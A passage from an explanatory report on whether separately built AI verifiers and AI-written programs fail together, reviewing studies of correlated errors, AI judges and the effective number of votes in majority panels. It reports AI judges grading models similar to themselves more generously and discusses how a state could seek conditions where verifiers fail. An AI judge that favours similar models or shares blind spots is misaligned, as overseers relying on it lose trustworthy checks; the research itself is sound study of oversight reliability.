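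That is some evidence that the programs agree more in their failures when the inputs are unusual, but the scores exaggerate the increase. Such a score grows with the number of tests. Two programs that fail the same tests score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on 21. There were about twice as many edge-case tests, so much of the rise could come from the number of tests alone.

The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, even though most of them had the same mistake. The task was to decide whether certain values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of checking where the values were. Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse among the students' programs, where unrelated mistakes led to failures on the same inputs. So two programs whose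 failures overlap little on a set of tests may still share a mistake, which might make them fail together on other inputs.

In another problem, many programs repeated a calculation step by step when a formula would have given the answer at once, and they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. In general, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This trend gives some reason to expect less overlap among the best current models, since most of the twelve models tested were small or old. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

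These figures apply only to problems that models sometimes solve and sometimes don't, because Nogueira and colleagues excluded 824 of their initial 1,651 problems as too hard for the models and 342 as too easy. They regard contest problems as a best case for independence, because the specifications are clear and complete, and they expect more overlap in ordinary software. Ambiguous specifications are a reasonable basis for that expectation, but larger programs also offer more places to make different mistakes.

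### One human program and one AI program

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI programmers with human ones. They took three problems from the Online Judge, the contest website that van der Meulen had used. One was van der Meulen's halving-and-tripling task, known as the 3n+1 problem. In Factovisors, a program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, and in Factors and Factorials, it must find the prime factors of a factorial. The human programs dated from before AI was widely used. The researchers requested 24,800 AI programs per problem from 14 models, in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

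Like van der Meulen, they measured the gain of one-out-of-two systems and recalculated it as they removed the least reliable programs. The table gives the gain once the remaining programs reached a certain average failure rate.

| Problem | Average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
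| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In both cases the mixed pair beat either kind of matched pair, which is more than Littlewood and Miller's mathematics guarantees. But the pairs have to be mixed deliberately. When Almeida and colleagues drew pairs at random from a pool of all the 3n+1 programs, the gain at the same failure rate was only 561, because many pairs consisted of two programs written by humans.

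For the 3n+1 problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. The covariance between the two difficulty functions was negative, and Littlewood and colleagues had seen no way to justify assuming this for a real system. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairs of AI programs with one in C++ and one in Java also had a gain of 44,378, more than twice the 20,000 expected under independence.

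The 3n+1 problem suggests why human and AI programs complemented each other. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial AI models failed only about 2.5% of the time. Each test gives the two ends of a range, the first between 1 and 100 and the second between 1 and 50. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 possible combinations. This match suggests that many human programmers assumed the smaller number would come first. Programs from downloadable models, which were mostly weaker, had trouble with the same tests as the human programs.

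The commercial models may have avoided the trap because their training data described it. Almeida and colleagues point out that solutions and discussions of such problems have been online for years. If that is why the models avoided it, the low overlap depends partly on how well known the problem is, and the overlap might be higher for a new task with an equally awkward special case.

The very large gains need even more caution. With 5,000 tests, a program that fails any test has a failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000. An average of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires at least 95% of the programs in the pool to pass every test. The gain then depends on the few remaining faulty programs and whether their failures happen to overlap. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can distort the result.

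Their largest gain, more than 2.9 million, came from pairing human programs with programs from the downloadable models on the 3n+1 problem. They call this value deceptive and attribute the pair's reliability almost entirely to the human program. A rough calculation from the published pool sizes shows that a gain this large corresponds to about one joint failure among some 240 billion combinations of a human program, an AI program and a test, so a second joint failure would have halved it.

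Before the researchers removed unreliable programs, mixed pairs had much smaller gains of about 2 for the 3n+1 problem, 8 for Factors and Factorials and 15 for Factovisors. These figures are easier to trust. They also barely changed when the researchers adjusted the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A higher temperature made pairs of AI programs somewhat more diverse for two of the problems, but it also reduced the number of usable programs, by nearly half for Factovisors.

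On Factors and Factorials, the AI programs failed at high rates on almost all of the 99 tests, while the human programs mostly passed. Almeida and colleagues suspect that many AI programs did the arithmetic correctly but didn't format the answer exactly as the checker required. A wrongly formatted answer is still a failure if another program has to read it. But if they are right, the low overlap between human and AI failures is weak evidence that people and models reason differently, because it compares mistakes in arithmetic with misplaced spaces. After the less reliable programs were removed, human pairs did better than AI pairs on this problem, with a gain of 2,093 against 1,206 at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

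### What the three experiments have in common

All three groups found that AI-written programs usually fail together more often than independence predicts, and that combining them usually helps anyway. Their estimates of how much it helps differ, mostly because they measured different things. Ron and colleagues counted the failures of majority votes on one task. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether a vote solved a whole problem. Almeida and colleagues removed most of the faulty programs, then studied pairs that need only one correct member. A gain of several thousand in Almeida's experiment is therefore compatible with an effectiveness of 0.43 in Nogueira's.

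One can put Ron and colleagues' results on a scale like Nogueira's by dividing the number of failures that voting removed by the number it would have removed if the programs had failed independently. The AI-written launch interceptor programs score about 0.66, and only 0.29 without the worst version. Knight and Leveson's student-written programs score 0.95. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the students' worst versions one at a time, the gain never fell below about 7, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.86. Voting therefore helped the AI programs less than the students' programs on this task. Almeida and colleagues found the opposite on the 3n+1 problem, where AI pairs had much larger gains than human pairs. So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI programmers are more alike than human ones.

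Studies also disagree about how much mixing programming languages helps. Ron and colleagues found the same failures in all three languages they used, and Nogueira and colleagues found a small benefit from mixing languages. Almeida and colleagues found large benefits, but mainly among highly reliable programs, where a few faults determine the result. The first two findings are probably the better guide for ordinary use.

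The source of a program matters more than the instructions its author receives. Several programs from one model gave the least protection, and programs from different models gave more. On two of three problems, combining programs from a human and a model gave the most. Using different models still doesn't guarantee protection, since the 18 programs with the same failures came from several companies' tools.

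### From writing programs to judging claims

The two states in the treaty example want their AI verifiers to judge sites, not to write programs, but in both tasks several models receive the same material and may take the same wrong shortcut. If three verifiers shared a misconception like the one about circles, they could all accept the same false claim, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

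A coding agent, however, makes its mistake once, and the program repeats the mistake on every input that triggers it. The 419 shared failures came from essentially one confusion. A verifier makes a fresh judgement about each site, so its errors may be more scattered. A program's text also stays fixed, and once somebody notices the wrong circle, they can correct it in all 18 programs. A misconception in a trained model is harder to find and remove.

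In other respects, programs have the advantage over verifiers. A program receives exact numbers and a complete specification, but a verifier may receive a blurred image or a picture of a disguised building. Such evidence can mislead every verifier, however differently they were trained. The researchers could also calculate the right answers, so they could discard bad programs before holding any votes. The two states would know the truth for certain at only a few sites, and those might not resemble the sites where someone is cheating.

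The choice of inputs also matters. The million radar tracks were random, and Jones found that just moving the points closer together could almost quadruple the failure rate. A state with something to hide would look for conditions in which verifiers fail.

The numbers for programs do not apply to verifiers. Two programs that rarely fail can fail together hundreds of times as often as independence predicts. For two verifiers that are each wrong on 5% of sites, the factor is at most 20, because they cannot both be wrong on more than 5% of sites. But at a factor of 20 they would be wrong about exactly the same sites, and if the third verifier was too, the majority vote would be no more accurate than a single verifier.

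## Whether separately trained AI models make the same mistakes, and why

Studies that gave many AI models the same questions and checked whether they got the same ones wrong are a closer comparison for AI verifiers. Nearly all of them tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. The models shared far more errors than they would have if they had failed independently, but how many more depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

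### The same wrong answer

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The other, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

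For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Helm, the average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, random choice would produce a match 12.7% of the time, but the average pair matched 42.3% of the time.

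Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and exam writers try to make them tempting. Suppose that one wrong option on each question attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that chose independently would then match 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time when both were wrong. Some of the matching on Helm probably comes from this uneven appeal of the wrong options.

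But tempting options can't explain why some pairs match much more often than others, so similarity between particular models matters too. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They used a stricter baseline for agreement, estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from the choices of other models. On all ten sets, the more two models differed in how they structured free-form writing, the less their agreement tended to exceed this baseline, though the link was modest.

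Models may also give the same answers because they prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that such a preference was the largest shared pattern among 24 models after overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. It came mostly from one very small model, so it is probably a minor problem when comparing strong models.

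The match rate also omits how often two verifiers are both wrong, which matters most because two verifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. Tieman and Markou include both rates by multiplying the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is by the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' main figures measure only the second probability.

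### Allowing for accuracy

Counting how often two models agree has a different problem, which is that accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure called CAPA to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

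A language model gives each option a probability. The observed agreement on a question is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random using its own probabilities. Goel and colleagues average this over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models would achieve if they gave the right option the same average probabilities, a and b, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With k options per question,

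expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

For example, suppose that two verifiers give definite yes-or-no answers, each is wrong on 5% of sites, and both are wrong on 2.5%. They are both right on 92.5%, so they agree on 95%. Independent verifiers would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. CAPA is therefore (95 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or 0.47. When there are two options and the verifiers are equally accurate, as here, CAPA equals the correlation between their errors across cases.

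Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key, and used CAPA to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. This is partly because good judges resemble good models, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the model being marked, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

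Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model as a judge and marked the others against its answers. Mistakes that a model shared with the judge counted as correct, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company. A verifier checking a report by a similar model could miss errors for the same reason.

### Two high figures

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro asked each model for the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes, taken from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

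This method produces high correlations even between forecasters with nothing in common, because it subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. When an event happens, both errors are negative or zero, and when it doesn't, both are positive or zero. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each forecaster's probabilities is 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

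0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

The 0.77 therefore can't be compared with a correlation between right-or-wrong answers, and it doesn't show that the three models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. That range probably comes from a different kind of measurement, because human forecasts of yes-or-no events would show the same inflation. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is more informative than the 0.77.

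Kim and colleagues' third dataset has the same weakness. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers calculated each model's errors by subtracting the same human ratings from its ratings. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

The other high figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The questions had four options, as on Helm, but the 87% doesn't necessarily mean that these models were more alike than Helm's. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, questions that few models failed push it up. A question that only one model failed would count as 100%, and a question that two models failed would count as 50% even if they chose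 different wrong options.

There were only 5 questions out of 305 that all 15 models failed. The study is still good evidence of shared errors, because a majority vote of all 15 was less accurate than the best model alone.

### Training text, architecture and training methods

Researchers most often attribute shared mistakes to overlapping training text. Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models could learn the same misconceptions from it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that buying models from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, citing this overlap as well as common base models and common tests. Overlapping training text is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect.

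Spiro suggests that the models learned to overestimate on certain topics from people's writing. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to overestimate on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, and they couldn't have learned this from chatbots that didn't exist yet. But the correlation rests on only five topics, and it was −0.28 for questions settled after ChatGPT's release.

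*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a similar puzzle in a test of only 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of them wrong, and most of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models were confident. Biases in the training text or flaws in the questions could explain this. To isolate the effect of training text, researchers would need models that differ only in that text. Kim and colleagues' regressions and Goel and colleagues' comparisons don't measure how much training text two models share.

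The evidence on architecture, the design of the network that does the calculations, is more direct. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions, after allowing for company, size and accuracy. Coming from the same company raised it by 6.6 points. However, many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are modified versions of another developer's model. Two models with the same architecture may have started out as the same trained model, so the 7.6 points probably include the effect of shared training.

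Most language models are transformers, but the Falcon family also includes a model with a different architecture, called Mamba. In a more controlled comparison, Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for pairs of models with similar accuracy, before and after instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
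|---|---|---|
| Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama (transformer) | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral (transformer) | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama (transformer) | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral (transformer) | 0.011 | 0.058 |

One study concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make models diverse, but its figures are a little more encouraging. Replacing the Falcon transformer with the Mamba model cut the similarity to Llama and Mistral by more than half, both before and after tuning. However, this comparison uses only one Mamba model, which may differ from the Falcon transformer in ways besides architecture.

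Instruction tuning had a larger effect, making all five pairs more alike by factors of nearly two to nearly seven. Goel and colleagues conjecture that companies tune their models on similar data, and Spiro conjectures that training on human feedback pushes models toward similar habits.

Part of the increase may also come from how CAPA is calculated. Two identical models that are always undecided between two options agree half the time, as independent models would, so their CAPA is 0. If they become certain of their answers, and are sometimes wrong, their CAPA rises to 1. Tuning that only made models more confident would therefore raise CAPA.

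### Learning from other models

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. This could pass mistakes directly from one model to another, even when different companies built them. Tieman and Markou list distillation, similar data and similar architectures as possible reasons why the models they tested were so alike, but they call this an intuition.

Goel and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what a strong model can learn from a weaker one, and it is also relevant to distillation. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. They did this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Each task had two possible answers, so when the small and larger models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong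 answer.

On questions that the small model got wrong and the correctly trained copy got right, the copy trained on the small model's labels was wrong about 28% of the time. That is well above the roughly 11% of answers that changed when Goel and colleagues trained on a different random part of the data, so the larger model appears to have learned some of the small model's mistakes. This is an inference from their published accuracies, and the true effect is probably smaller than the gap suggests, because answers to difficult questions are likely to change more easily.

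The larger model also avoided most of the mistakes, answering the other 72% of these questions correctly. These were small models trained on one task at a time. How much distillation contributes to shared errors among the best commercial models is still conjecture.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

As in the Eckhardt–Lee model, AI models may fail together because some cases are harder than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the best test of this. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, so Kohli could use their disagreement to measure difficulty.

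Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty for people and shuffled each model's errors among the items within each level. This kept each model's error rate at each level the same but removed any other reason for two models to fail on the same item. Shuffling reduced the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation.

But an item that is easy for people may be hard for models. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although this was the right label for only about one item in six overall. The models seem to share a tendency to label items as contradictions when people don't. Those items are hard in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, but they may be hard because of similar training text or methods, so the "hard cases" explanation is compatible with the others.

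Goel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how many models failed it, which is closer to Eckhardt and Lee's definition. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, except that it rose slightly for the hardest questions.

Some shared errors come from the test, and training different models would not fix them. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions on Colombian law that the fewest models got right. Two were about a government resolution that the models had not been given, one was about a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

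### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different companies. In the code study, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies used different measures.

| Measure | What counts as similar | Stronger models |
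|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, main measure | Choosing the same wrong option when both are wrong | More alike |
| Kim and colleagues, alternative measure | Choosing the same wrong option when at least one is wrong | More alike on Helm; no clear trend on Hugging Face |
| Goel and colleagues, CAPA | Choosing the same option more often than independent models would | More alike |
| Goel and colleagues, error consistency | Being right or wrong on the same questions more often than independent models would | More alike |
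| Nogueira and colleagues | Failing the same tests more often than chance predicts | Less alike |

In the table, error consistency also rises with accuracy, even though it ignores which wrong answer a model gives, much as Nogueira and colleagues' measure does. The table therefore doesn't support the obvious explanation that strong models might fail on different questions but choose the same tempting option when they fail together.

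The lack of a trend on Hugging Face doesn't settle the matter either, because that measure doesn't correct for chance. If models failed independently, two weak models would both be wrong on a larger share of the questions that either got wrong than two strong models. So if strong pairs share errors at the same rate as weak pairs, their rate may be further above chance.

A better explanation is that the studies compared strong models with different sets of models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. Nogueira and colleagues compared strong models with a set of mostly small or old ones. Weak models have many failures that strong models don't share, so strong models can resemble each other more while resembling weak models less. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, too, matches were most frequent when both models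 were accurate.

The tasks may also matter, because a program can go wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice exam question has only a few wrong answers. Flawed answer keys can also make strong models look alike. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of questions, and the models answer those questions correctly. If the key marks 40% of a model's answers as wrong, one in eight of those apparent errors is really a correct answer. If it marks 10% as wrong, half of them are, so two models this strong would seem to share many mistakes on questions they had both answered correctly.

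Two rival states would presumably both choose strong verifiers, so comparisons between equally accurate models are more relevant. Those comparisons give no reason to expect better verifiers to fail more independently.

### American and Chinese models

Commercial models from the United States and China provide the closest evidence on verifiers built by rival states, because they come from separate, competing companies under different governments.

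Using models from different developers lowers error correlation somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found a correlation of 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models and found smaller differences. On a mixture of fairly easy questions, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On harder questions, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

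Of the 96 pairs of models from different families in Chen's study, 40 consisted of an American and a Chinese model. Chen doesn't give a separate average correlation for these 40, but it must have been at least about 0.35 on both sets of questions if the other 56 pairs were no more alike than models from the same family. At an error correlation of 0.35, two verifiers that were each wrong on 5% of sites would each be wrong on about 38% of the sites that the other misjudged.

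Two of Kohli's nine models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, were Chinese. The lowest error correlation between any two of the nine was 0.16, so no American–Chinese pair was close to independent.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the errors three models made when classifying texts from the debates, and gives figures for individual pairs of models.

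| Pair | Both wrong, out of cases where at least one was | Same wrong label when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (US) and Qwen-2.5 (China) | 64% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) and Qwen-2.5 (China) | 61% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) and gpt-oss-120B (US) | 57% | 46% |

The two American models shared no more errors with each other than with the Chinese one, though this is a single comparison on a task where people might reasonably disagree about the right label.

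The closest match to a panel of verifiers is *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), in which one American model, GPT, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qianwen (Qwen), marked students' short answers. A score of 3 or more counted as a pass, and anything lower as a fail. GPT made 154 pass/fail errors, DeepSeek 159 and Qianwen 169, and all three were wrong on the same 89 answers. The top 10% of cases by disagreement numbered 100, which implies about 1,000 answers in total. If the models had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on about four.

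GPT wrongly passed as many answers as it wrongly failed, while Qianwen wrongly failed almost three times as many as it wrongly passed. Even so, both Chinese models were also wrong on more than half of the answers GPT misjudged. In some of these cases, the models may have applied a reasonable standard that the human markers didn't.

Chinese and American models do differ when the subject is one of their countries. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Chinese culture in which the Chinese models answered every multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank question correctly, and no American model did. On other questions, models from both countries gave wrong answers. In the test on Colombian law, where neither country has an obvious advantage, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 gave the answers closest to those of the best American models. But that similarity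 includes correct answers, which accurate models share anyway.

Many of the models in these comparisons are old by late 2026. Tieman and Markou's set includes GPT-5.6, which is newer than the OpenAI models in Chen's study or the Colombian one. They note that the stronger models answered nearly every question correctly on several of the tests. When two models make very few mistakes, it takes many more questions to measure how much those mistakes overlap.

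None of these models learned to judge treaty compliance from a government's own images. Verifiers trained on separate secret archives might have less in common than chatbots trained on the public internet, or more if both governments saved time by adapting the same downloadable model. Kim and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of them an image-reading model based on the text-only Llama line. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

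## What a majority vote of AI judges gains

The two states can't tell from an error correlation of 0.4 between AI models alone whether a vote among their verifiers would remove most of the errors or hardly any. Kohli converted such correlations into the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel. By this measure, nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. On three of four tasks, the most accurate judge alone did better than the vote.

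### The effective number of votes

If the judges err independently, the share of a large panel that is wrong stays close to its average from case to case, and the majority is seldom wrong. If their errors are correlated, the share varies widely, with hardly any judge wrong on some cases and nearly all wrong on others.

The variance of the share measures these swings. Let each judge's score have variance v, and let every pair of judges have error correlation φ. The variance of the sum of k scores consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to φv. Dividing the sum by k to get the share divides its variance by k²:

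variance of the share = [kv + k(k − 1)φv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Survey researchers use the same formula, because interviewing nine people from one street tells them less than interviewing nine people from all over the country. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391 on the main task, so

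n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes, n, approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 for these judges. The first five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

| Error correlation | Three judges | Nine judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
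| 0.66 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth less than three judges with a correlation of 0.1. The bottom row roughly represents asking the same model repeatedly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 among repeated verdicts from one judge. Going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy on a difficult test from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues let the probability of error vary from case to case, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, their predictions came within 2 points of the real results.

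### Nine judges against the best one

Kohli's sentence pairs came from the MNLI dataset. The nine judges also labelled a similar dataset, SNLI, and a third, AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. All three have 100 human labels per item. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the task is to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and each item has a fixed correct choice. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset.

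Kohli simulated an independent panel on the three human-labelled datasets to find out how well it would do. Each simulated judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the real one, at the same rate for items of similar difficulty, but regardless of what the others did.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
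| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The judges were least independent on RewardBench, where the panel was also most accurate. The effective number of votes therefore measures how much the panel has gained from having several members, not how good the panel is.

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because you can't know which judge is best without the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI and RewardBench, but someone who chose it for MNLI for that reason would have got 68.3%, well below the panel's 72.0%. The average judge got 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote helped someone who didn't know which judge to trust.

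All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven model families left 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average group of seven judges.

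Kohli also tried alternatives to a simple majority vote. One method estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers. Another weights each judge by its accuracy. The best result from either was on AlphaNLI, where the first method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap to an independent panel. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

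Weighting by accuracy achieved so little because the judges' weights were nearly equal. On MNLI, their accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so any five judges still outweighed any four, and the weighted vote could never overturn a majority. More unequal weights could overturn one, but this would help only when most judges are wrong, and the votes contain little information about when that happens.

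### Are the errors really errors?

On the three human-labelled datasets, a judge counts as wrong when it disagrees with the most common human label. That standard is questionable when the annotators disagree, and they often did. At least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If all nine judges choose a reasonable minority reading, they all count as wrong, which raises the error correlation even though none has made a mistake.

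This probably happened quite often. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the people. Across the 51 items, an average of 35% of people chose the panel's answer. The objection weakens the accuracy figures for these datasets, so the 22-point gap on MNLI shouldn't be attributed entirely to judges' mistakes.

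But the judges also failed together on clearer items. On the 179 items where people mostly agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, which doesn't rely on these human labels, they were worth 1.99.

Computer code provides a cleaner test, because running a program can show that it is wrong. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, asked seven models from seven companies whether 3,241 AI-written programs were correct, and checked their verdicts by running test suites. The seven verdicts were worth only 2.61 independent votes. The majority was right about 82.4% of the programs, compared with 87.2% for the best judge and 73.7% for the average judge (calculated from the published accuracies). Accepting every program unchecked would have been right 80.4% of the time, almost as accurate as the vote.

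In Shu's data, the panel was wrong in 38% of its 4–3 votes and about 14% of its votes of 5–2 or wider, so a close vote is a useful warning. But most of the panel's errors, 370 of 569, came in the wider votes because there were far more of them.

How much of the correlation could ambiguity explain? Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred that people had given to each item. These simulated people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Because the draws are independent, the simulated people fail together only because some items divide opinion more than others, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Differences in difficulty therefore cost ten people about half of their votes, while nine AI judges lost about three quarters of theirs. (Ten real people might do worse than the simulated ones, since friends or colleagues may share opinions.)

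Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoided having to define an error. They gave 32 models the same three tasks and compared how the models' votes split with how people's votes split. If 60% of people chose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a perfect panel would split the same way. The 32 judges reproduced the human split about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By the right-or-wrong measure, they were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

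A third measure, of how varied the judges' deviations from the human split were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The figure of two effective votes therefore depends on the panel, the task and the measure, though all three figures are far below 32. Li and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would match the human split only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people would.

### Why earlier work favoured panels

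*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) had recommended panels two years earlier. Kohli attributes the difference to the paper comparing the panel with its average member, but the paper's main comparison was between a panel of three small models and GPT-4, a large model that many researchers then used as their only judge. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows the judges' agreement with people on three sets of questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

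| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

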